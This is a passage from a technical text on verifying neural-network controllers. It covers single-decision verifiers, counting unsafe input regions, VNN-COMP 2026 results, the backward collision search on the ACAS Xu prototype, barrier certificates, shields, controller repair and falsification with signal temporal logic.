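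## Checking single decisions of a neural-network policy

When a policy's inputs vary continuously, a checker can't build a Markov chain by running the network on one state at a time. Neural-network verifiers instead analyse the network's arithmetic over a whole region of inputs. They usually leave out the environment and check only whether any input in a region X makes the network choose an unsafe action in a single decision.

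In their survey, Marzari and colleagues give an example from robot navigation. A network turns lidar readings and the goal's position into three scores, y₀ for "forward", y₁ for "left" and y₂ for "right", and the robot takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must never go forward, even if sensor noise changes each reading by up to ε. The input set X is a box containing every input whose readings lie within ε of the true ones. The set Y of unsafe outputs contains those in which y₀ is at least as large as y₁ and y₂. The verifier has to find an input in X whose output is in Y, or prove that there is none.

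The safe and unsafe sets are easy to confuse when writing Y. The survey defines Y as the unsafe set, but in this example writes it as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which describes the safe outputs. With that formula, a verifier would report a violation as soon as it found an input that makes the robot turn. In VNN-LIB, the standard file format for such questions, the engineer has to describe the violation and so must first negate the requirement.

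### Splitting on the neurons

Most networks that verifiers handle use ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Each ReLU neuron therefore has two cases. Everything else in a simple network is linear, so fixing a case for every neuron makes the whole network linear. Linear programming can then quickly decide whether some input in X gives an output in Y. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 neurons each, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

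*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of these splits, and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu. The solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to.

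For example, take a network with one input and two neurons,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1,

with x between −1 and 1, and the property y ≤ 0.5. Let a and b be the outputs of the two neurons. A violation needs a + b > 1.5. The solver might start from x = 0 and a = b = 0.8, although a should be 0 when x is 0. Changing x to 0.8 repairs a, but now b should be 0. If b is 0, a has to exceed 1.5, and so does x, which is outside the region. The solver then splits on the first neuron. If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so a + b is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, and the sum is again at most 1. Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds.

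Some networks need very many splits, because the problem is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Such a network can encode a logical formula. Let each input between 0 and 1 stand for a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause "p or q or not r", a neuron computes ReLU(r − p − q), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values between 0 and 1, we add x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms can be 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve SAT quickly for every formula, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

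### Bounding the output

Bound propagation doesn't consider the cases one by one. It computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it, and so arrives at a range that contains every possible output. For the small network above, this gives:

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 |

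On the full region, the verifier's upper bound on y is 1, so it can neither prove nor refute y ≤ 0.5. The bound is too loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although they can't both output 1 for the same x. Splitting the region at x = 0 lowers the bound to 0 on each half, which proves the property. Branch-and-bound repeats this process, computing bounds and splitting any region where they are inconclusive.

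The computed set of outputs is generally an over-approximation. Every decision in X is safe if this set doesn't overlap Y, and unsafe if the set lies entirely inside Y. If the set only partly overlaps Y, the verifier has to split the problem or search for a concrete violation. As the survey defines this method, it reports a violation only when the set lies entirely inside Y. Taken literally, this means a network that makes the unsafe choice on half of X would pass.

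How the verifier splits depends on the network. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so dividing the input box works well. An image has thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one pixel at a time would hardly tighten the bounds, so verifiers usually split on the cases of individual neurons.

Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits. Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels and the sum is at most 1. This proves y ≤ 0 without splitting. For the lower bound on a ReLU, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible, and works on many parts of the problem at once on a graphics processor.

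### Mapping the whole unsafe region

Enumeration methods compute the whole set of inputs in X that lead to an unsafe action. This distinguishes a network that fails a check at an isolated point from one that fails on half of X. Developers can then collect more training data from the unsafe region, or build a shield that overrides the policy there.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes an exact method that calls an ordinary verifier up to twice for each box of inputs, to check whether the box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the method halves the box and repeats the check on each half. If we tighten the property of the small network to y ≤ −0.5, the method splits the region at 0 and then at −0.5 and 0.5. Apart from the boundary points, it finds the two outer quarters unsafe and the two inner ones safe,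 so half the region is unsafe. In the paper's example with two inputs on a grid of 10,201 points, 8,951 points, or 87.7 per cent, are unsafe.

Exact counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In the encoding above, each assignment that makes the formula true corresponds to exactly one input with output 0, so counting those inputs also counts the formula's solutions. Counting solutions can be very hard even when finding one solution is easy.

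Faster methods settle for an approximation. The tool presented in *PREMAP* (2024) uses linear bounds to find pieces that lie entirely inside the unsafe region. ε-ProVe, from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), and the newer RF-ProVe rely on random samples, so they may include some safe inputs by mistake. The survey compares them on VCAS, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance:

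| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Share of the result that is wrong | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |

The methods probably found such similar shares because they stop at a target, which for PREMAP was 90 per cent. On Dubin's rejoin, a harder control task, PREMAP found 78.7 per cent of the region in 656 seconds, while RF-ProVe found 90.08 per cent in 66 seconds. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, who developed RF-ProVe, report these figures in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025).

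RF-ProVe trains decision trees to propose boxes of inputs that appear entirely unsafe, then tests random inputs from each box. If all n tested inputs are unsafe and n ≥ ln δ / ln R, then at least a share R of the box is unsafe, with confidence 1 − δ. For 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of a box is unsafe, the test needs 459 inputs. If less than 99 per cent of the box were unsafe, the chance of drawing only unsafe inputs would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1 per cent.

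A shield that misses a tenth of the unsafe region is worse than one that treats a few safe inputs as unsafe, because it leaves the policy unrestricted in the part it misses. A shield therefore needs an over-approximation of the region, which PREMAP can also compute. On the VCAS networks, PREMAP's over-approximations met the target of at most 1.1 times the true volume.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers, reported by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 24 groups of tasks, up from 16 a year earlier, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on eight teams. Of its 3,373 tasks, these tools solved:

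| Tool | Solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries linear bounds without splitting. Simple methods like these could solve nearly half the tasks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code.

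The difficulty of a task depends on more than the size of the network:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

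Some VGG-16 tasks allow only one pixel to change, which keeps X small. The transformer tasks, in contrast, exclude any that basic linear bounds could already prove. The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of all tasks, and without them α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94 to 91 per cent.

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu task within the 116-second limit, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. In the original experiments, some of these checks took days and some never finished.

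A correct answer earns 10 points and a penalty subtracts 150. The penalty totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so they are not a count of unsound answers. Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer blames its poor performance partly on a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. SobolBox, by design, can report "safe" after estimating the range of outputs from samples, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

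The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, a working counterexample settles it, but a wrong "safe" verdict scores as correct if nobody refutes it. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported all 200 transformer tasks as safe. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks on them. It may handle transformers unusually well, or some of its verdicts may be wrong. The task designers had removed most of the tasks with counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose an unsound verifier.

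SoundnessBench is meant to fill this gap with 60 tasks, some of which have counterexamples that gradient searches rarely find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 and received a penalty on the other one. Vibecheck solved 53 with no penalties, and NeuralSAT solved 27 and received eight penalties.

Unlike the hardware competition, the neural-network verification competition doesn't require certificates for "safe" verdicts, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal. Rounding adds another uncertainty, because many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step. A proof with a very small margin may therefore not hold for the network as it runs.

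### What a single decision leaves out

A policy can pass a one-step check at every state the engineer tests and still lead to a collision. Suppose the robot needs two steps to turn away from an obstacle, but X contains only readings with the obstacle one step ahead. The network may choose "left" everywhere in X, and the robot still crashes because it should have turned one step earlier. The engineer could enlarge X, but deciding by how much requires knowing how the robot moves, and the check doesn't include that information.

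Small errors can also add up. In a corridor, a rule might let the robot drift at most 1 centimetre per step. A policy that always drifts 1 centimetre to the left satisfies the rule in every state, yet it reaches a wall 30 centimetres away after 30 steps.

A one-step check can also raise false alarms. A box of lidar readings lets every beam vary independently, so it may include combinations that no real obstacle produces, or states that the policy never enters. Marzari and colleagues point out that if the network has a memory, the box may also contain memory states that no sequence of observations could have created. To find out whether a violation can actually occur, or whether a series of acceptable decisions ends in a crash, the verifier has to model how the robot moves and follow the robot and the network together over many steps.

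## Checking a neural-network policy together with its environment

A policy and its environment form a closed loop. The policy picks an action, the action changes the state, and the new state is the policy's next input. To check the loop, the engineer supplies a set X₀ of initial states, a set U of unsafe states, and a function f that gives the next state for each state and action. The question is whether any trace that starts in X₀ and follows

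sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))

ever enters U. The lock posed the same question, but positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, so the checker has to follow whole regions of states instead of single ones.

### Following a region forward

The checker starts with X₀, bounds the actions that the policy can take there, and computes a region that contains every possible next state. It then repeats this from the new region. If none of the regions overlaps U, no trace is unsafe at any of those steps. A car could still pass through an obstacle between two safe positions, so *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) also computes a "tube" that contains every state the system can pass through between two decisions. If the states reachable at one step all lie within those of the step before, no later step can reach a new state, and the result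 holds for all time.

Each region is an over-approximation, and its error carries over into the next one. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with a wall 30 centimetres to either side of the centre line. It starts within 10 centimetres of the line, and its policy halves the offset at every step, so the true offset is at most 5 centimetres after one step. A checker that uses plain intervals computes a range of −10 to 10 for the offset d and −5 to 5 for the correction d/2. It then computes a range of −15 to 15 for the new offset, d − d/2, because it treats the two numbers as independent. Each step multiplies the range by 1.5, so after three steps it extends 33.75 centimetres to either side, and the checker reports a collision that can't happen.

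Splitting the region and using linear bounds reduce this error, as they do for a single decision, but some error remains at every step because a real network is not exactly linear. Marzari and colleagues note that the results become more conservative as the time horizon grows, and that the splitting needed to counter this limits how large a system the method can handle. No algorithm can decide the question exactly for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions.

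### Searching backwards from a collision

The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance are the best-known test case for such checks. The system's designers solved a Markov decision process to score every advisory in every situation, then trained networks about a thousand times smaller to replace the resulting table. Most later work on these networks checked single decisions, such as whether the system orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) instead checks whether the aircraft collide.

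The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Every second, one of them receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and both speeds. It then advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
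- The system's own aircraft also keeps a constant speed.
- It follows each advisory immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- The sensors make no errors.

A proof of safety under these conditions would give little assurance about real flights, where intruders turn and pilots react late. A collision found under them is more informative, because neither the pilot nor the sensors could have caused it.

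Instead of analysing the networks' arithmetic, Bak and Tran changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network. Every state in a grid cell then leads to the same advisory, and running the network once per cell reveals which one. As with building a Markov chain from a policy, this needs only the network's outputs. To avoid examining every cell, they searched backwards:

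1. Divide all collision states into small regions. A collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.
2. For a region and the advisory that led to it, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because a steady turn rotates the aircraft's velocity, which is a linear operation that the search can reverse.
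3. Run the network on every grid cell that overlaps these earlier states, and keep only the cells where it gives that advisory. Do this for each of the five advisories that could have come before, since each has its own network.
4. If a kept cell lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, report a trace. Otherwise repeat from step 2 with the states that remain.

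The first grid used steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. The collision states cover 4 position squares, 11 ranges of own speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed and 240 ranges of heading. Combining these with five previous advisories, and with separate cases for level flight and changing altitude, gives 1,267,200 partitions.

If the search finds no trace, the rounded system is safe. Suppose the rounded system had a trace that ended in a collision. The last state would lie in one of the partitions. The state a second earlier would be among the possible predecessors, and the network would give the advisory that leads to the next state, so the search would keep it. The same applies to every earlier state, so the search would follow the trace back to its start and report it.

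A reported trace may still exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the method refines the grid and searches again. They proved that this eventually either shows the rounded system to be safe or finds a real collision in the original. The main case in the proof is a small ball of initial states that all receive the same advisories and all lead to a collision. Since each advisory moves the aircraft by a reversible linear operation, the ball ends up as a region of collision states with nonzero volume. Once the grid is fine enough, a whole partition fits inside that region, and the search from there leads back to the ball. The method is complete only in this limited sense, because the original system may be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe. A safety proof therefore applies only to aircraft that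 use the rounded version.

### The collisions that the search found

Bak and Tran set out to prove the system safe, but the search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one trace, a fast intruder comes into range and the system immediately orders a turn, but its own aircraft is too slow to get away. A longer range might fix this.

In a second, more worrying trace, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system orders a turn back into that path. Evaluations of such systems often compare the number of collisions in simulation with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

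A third trace lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause of the collision.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They had no such proof for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the original networks had a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

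For comparison, they ran 1.5 million random simulations under the same assumptions and repeated this a hundred times:

| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of collisions in 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in any simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Highest own speed in a collision reported from the backward search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

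A tester who ran 1.5 million simulations with changing altitude would most likely have seen no collisions. Earlier simulations of the networks gave a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000, but they included sensor noise, so they couldn't show whether the noise or the networks caused the collisions.

These results concern an early prototype that is not in service, and similar networks have passed narrower checks. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that networks inspired by the same family of systems were safe if the aircraft's motion stayed within certain bounds, but looser bounds led to potentially unsafe encounters. HCAS, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes as an open-source proof of concept, is a simpler relative of the prototype. A forward analysis of HCAS took 227 hours of processor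 time with both speeds fixed. Bak and Tran's search proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe at the same two speeds in 60.6 seconds, using about two hours of processor time. The forward method can allow for pilot delay and sensor error, which Bak and Tran's search did not.

### Barrier certificates

A check that follows the system step by step covers only as many steps as it computes, unless the regions stop growing. A barrier certificate covers all of them at once. It is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

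- B ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- No step of the closed loop leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0.

The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant, like the condition that linked the lock to the critical section. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes them as a region that contains the initial states but no unsafe ones, and that trajectories starting inside never leave.

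Consider a car that drives towards a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. "The car has not hit the wall" isn't an inductive invariant, because a car 1 metre from the wall at 20 metres per second has not hit it yet but is about to. At speed v the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at a speed of 20. If p is its distance from the wall, we can use

B(p, v) = v²/10 − p,

which is positive when the car no longer has room to stop. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. The third condition therefore holds if the policy brakes fully whenever anything less would make B positive. This is a condition on single decisions, so a neural-network verifier can check it, however long the car drives.

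*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides the work similarly. A proof about the physics, in a logic for systems with differential equations, establishes which actions are safe in each state. A verifier then checks that the network picks only those actions, without following the physical system and the network together over time. The main test was on networks that give an aircraft one of nine advisories to climb or descend.

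### Learning a certificate

For most systems, B is harder to write down than it was for the car. One approach is to train a second network to serve as the certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the certificate on sampled states, with a penalty wherever the certificate breaks one of the conditions. The verifier then searches the whole state space for a violation. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again. The training can be imprecise because the guarantee depends only on the verifier's last check. But if the loop never finishes, the engineer learns nothing about whether the system is safe.

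The final check can be hard. In continuous time, the third condition concerns the rate at which B changes along a trace, and a ReLU network has kinks where this rate is undefined. Some verifiers handle these kinks with stricter conditions, which can reject valid certificates. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids a separate check by computing the training penalty over whole sets of states, so that the certificate is valid once training converges. It was tested on three small benchmarks, using networks with ten or fewer neurons per layer.

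Another option is k-induction, in which the engineer chains together k copies of the network and the dynamics, starting from an arbitrary state. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, used it on a network that steers one spacecraft to dock with another. They proved a liveness property, that the spacecraft eventually enters a 0.7-metre square around its target. To make the proof feasible, they had to reduce the width of the controller's hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 and the initial distance from 150 metres to 5. They also changed the training reward to use the same distance measure as the induction.

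The safety requirement, that the spacecraft stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target, was harder. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports that even small networks learned to dock reliably, but even large ones did not reliably respect the speed limit. Docking takes at least 50 steps on average, so the chain of copies is very long, and the spacecraft often approaches in a spiral, which makes an inductive condition hard to find. The paper therefore combines a barrier certificate with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps decreasing until the system reaches its goal. Mandal and colleagues report that this combination gave them a provably safe controller. Their attempts to follow regions forwards or backwards produced no useful guarantee on this problem.

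### Shields

An engineer can restrict a policy's actions instead of proving that the policy is safe. A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces it if it is dangerous. Before the system runs, the engineer starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state in which all available actions can lead into the set. The result is the losing set, the states from which no choice of actions is guaranteed to avoid the unsafe states. The backward search on the lock added a state if even one transition led into the set, because nobody was choosing actions to avoid it. While the system runs, the shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is outside the losing set.

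Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and its policy decides once a second. If it keeps its speed, it will be 25 metres away a second later, but it needs 40 metres to stop. The shield therefore brakes now, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall. A cruder shield that checks only for a collision within the next second would let the car keep its speed at 45 metres and again at 25. It would intervene at 5 metres, when full braking can no longer prevent a crash.

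A shield's guarantee holds for any policy, including one retrained later. But a shield may also keep the policy from reaching its goal, since stopping forever is usually safe. It also needs the losing set, or at least a set that contains it, which takes a lot of computation to find. Marzari and colleagues note that shields for learned policies have worked mainly in small environments with discrete states.

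### Repairing a controller from its counterexamples

A shield leaves the policy unchanged. Engineers can correct the policy itself by retraining it on the failures, but this changes the whole network and may introduce new failures elsewhere. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, changes only the decisions that matter. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each.

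ReachECO follows the reachable regions forward until the next action could lead to an unsafe state. It then looks for a different action that lets the system continue safely. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier, so ReachECO goes back one step and looks for a change there that keeps the system safe for one step longer. For the car at 5 metres, it would have to go back to 45 metres to find an action that helps. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for one assignment that resolves all of them and stays close to the original policy. The forward check then resumes from the earliest step that the repair affects.

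A controller that ReachECO returns is safe for the number of steps checked, or for all time if the regions stop growing. If there is no repair that the checker could certify, the method reports an inconclusive result.

In one test, a car had to avoid hitting a slower car ahead of it. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time, taking about 19 seconds each when given only the unsafe states. When also given the losing set, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8 per cent of the controller's actions. Two methods based on fine-tuning also produced safe controllers from the same information, but changed 48 and 97 per cent of the actions. The repaired controllers earned higher average rewards than the originals.

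Another controller drove a car past obstacles without failing in 1,000 simulated runs, but the check found a possible violation after three steps. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the simulations missed a rare failure or the over-approximation caused a false alarm. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller then passed the check, which proves that it satisfies the specification.

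### Robots that navigate by lidar

A proof over many steps is often infeasible for robots with richer sensors, so researchers check many single steps instead. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to limit the expected cost of the worst tenth of its runs, rather than the average cost. For each state the robot visits, the paper bounds the actions the policy could take if every observation were slightly wrong, then simulates nine actions from this range for one control interval. The "safety rate" is the share of states in which none of the nine causes a collision.

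In simulation, the policy reached its goal in 98.3 per cent of runs and had a safety rate of 99.1 per cent. A rival policy had a lower average cost but a safety rate of only 97.4 per cent, so the check found a difference that the average cost did not show. The researchers acknowledge that their check does not prove closed-loop safety.

Over their 500 trials on a real robot, the collision rate rose from 1.7 to 8 per cent, while the safety rate barely changed, at 99.2 per cent. In the runs that ended in a collision, 91 per cent of the states still passed. A high share of safe steps is therefore weak evidence that a whole run is safe, since one unsafe step can cause a collision.

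### Policies with memory

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state that summarizes earlier observations, so it can choose different actions for the same observation. The checker therefore has to determine which hidden states can occur. A box, which gives a separate range for each component of the hidden state, also contains states that can't occur.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, record the hidden states that occur during training and train a classifier to recognise plausible ones. They then draw hidden states at random, discard those that the classifier rejects, and count how often the policy takes an undesired action in the rest. For robots that had to avoid obstacles on a grid, a million samples gave these violation rates:

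| Grid | Exact calculation | Sampling with the classifier | Sampling without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.44% | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | none within 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 4.94% |

The margins hold with 99 per cent confidence. The exact calculation took almost 18 minutes on the 8 × 8 grid, while sampling took a fraction of a second. Without the classifier, most reported violations on the smallest grid were false alarms.

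These results are estimates, not proofs. On the largest grid the margin of error is bigger than the estimate, so the true rate could be zero or above 3 per cent. The agreement on the 8 × 8 grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exact calculation used the same classifier. On the 4 × 4 grid the researchers could determine the possible hidden states exactly, and using the classifier instead made almost no difference. But they trained the classifier on histories from training, and a deployed robot may encounter different ones.

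### What limits closed-loop checks

Every proof of closed-loop safety depends on an accurate model of how the environment responds. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second instead of 40, and the barrier certificate is wrong. The engineer can allow for a range of braking forces, but this enlarges the regions and makes a proof harder. In the aircraft study, the proof assumes that the intruder never turns. Bak and Tran note that no system could guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that is trying to collide.

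The number of variables matters even more. The rounded aircraft state has five numbers, so halving every grid step produces 32 times as many cells. The lidar robot's state has 25 numbers, so the same change would produce about 34 million times as many. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more dimensions the most important challenge for future work. He and colleagues had to limit their hidden layers to 26 neurons even to bound single decisions.

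Long horizons are difficult even with few variables. Errors accumulate in a forward analysis, and a repair that goes back many steps must consider many combinations of actions. When ReachECO repaired the car controllers over a smaller range of initial distances, keeping a record of the losing states it found cut the average time from 163 seconds to 29.

A policy that takes camera images as input is harder to check. The aircraft networks receive distances and angles as numbers, so the checker can compute each input from the state. For a camera, it would need a function that maps every position of the robot to the image its camera would record, in any light and weather. An engineer could train another network to generate these images, but the proof would then cover only images like the generated ones. A simulator can at least give the policy some realistic images and run the loop with them,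 without a function that covers every case.

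## Searching for failures by simulation

A checker needs a model it can read, but a simulator only has to produce the next state from the current one. A simulator can include camera images, detailed physics and the real control software, even if that software is a compiled program whose code the testers can't see. Engineers use simulation when they have no readable model or the system is too large for a proof. Proofs about such systems often rely on simplified models or cover only part of the system, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Simulation avoids both limitations, but it covers only the runs engineers perform.

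If failures are rare, random runs will probably miss them. Falsification steers the runs towards a violation, but failing to find one does not prove that the system is safe.

### Scoring how close a trace comes to failure

An engineer needs more than a true-or-false result to guide a search. Two aircraft that pass 540 feet apart and two that pass five miles apart both satisfy "separation is always above 500 feet", but the first pair is much closer to violating it.

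Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to real-valued signals and real time. Its atomic propositions compare a signal with a number, and its operators have time bounds. For example, G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120) means that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. STL also gives each trace a robustness score for a given formula. The score is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its absolute value is the margin by which it does so.

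Suppose the separation of two aircraft is 900, 700, 540 and 620 feet at four moments. The margins above 500 feet are 400, 200, 40 and 120. "Always" takes the smallest, so the score is 40. The other rules are similar:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| signal ≥ c | signal minus c |
| not φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ, from time a to b | the smallest score of φ in that interval |
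| eventually φ, from time a to b | the largest score of φ in that interval |

On the same samples, "separation is above 800 feet at some point" scores 100, and the two requirements joined by "and" score 40. A score of 40 also means the requirement would still hold if every measurement were wrong by up to 39 feet. But the score depends only on the samples, so it misses any violation between two of them.

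### Minimising the score

Falsification looks for the initial state and inputs that give the lowest score, and stops as soon as a score is negative. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car that starts from rest and must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The inputs are the throttle and brake over 50 seconds. The paper specifies the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, and interpolates between them, so the search has to choose only ten numbers.

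With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the score is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which is a violation. Because the search chooses only ten numbers, it also can't find failures that occur only when the driver presses and releases the pedal several times between two of the chosen moments.

The score is calculated using minimums and maximums, so it can change abruptly, and a search that only accepts lower scores can get stuck. Most tools use methods that need no derivatives, such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck.

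Such methods get no guidance when many different inputs have exactly the same score. This can happen with requirements that concern the car's gear, because the gear is a whole number. If the inputs all score 0.5, for example, the search has no information about which of them is closer to causing a gear change.

Scores can also mislead when they combine signals with different units. Another requirement is that if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays at or below 35 for the first 4. "If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so the score is the larger of

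peak rpm − 3,000 and 35 − peak speed in the first 4 seconds.

The speed term is at most 35, so speed has no effect on the score while the engine peaks above 3,035 rpm. The search therefore tries gentle driving first, although a violation also requires high speed early on. Dividing each signal by its usual range reduces the problem. The tool ForeSee instead scores some parts of the formula numerically, treats the others as true or false, and searches for the best choice of which parts to score numerically.

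### Looking for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, the method of Lee and colleagues, looks for the most likely path to a failure rather than the lowest score. The lowest score can be less useful, because a search that controls the other traffic will find collisions that no driver could have avoided, such as when an oncoming car swerves into our lane at the last moment.

It treats the search as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner controls the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, and tries to make the system fail. The learner receives three kinds of reward:

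- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a large bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, meaning how close the system came to failing.

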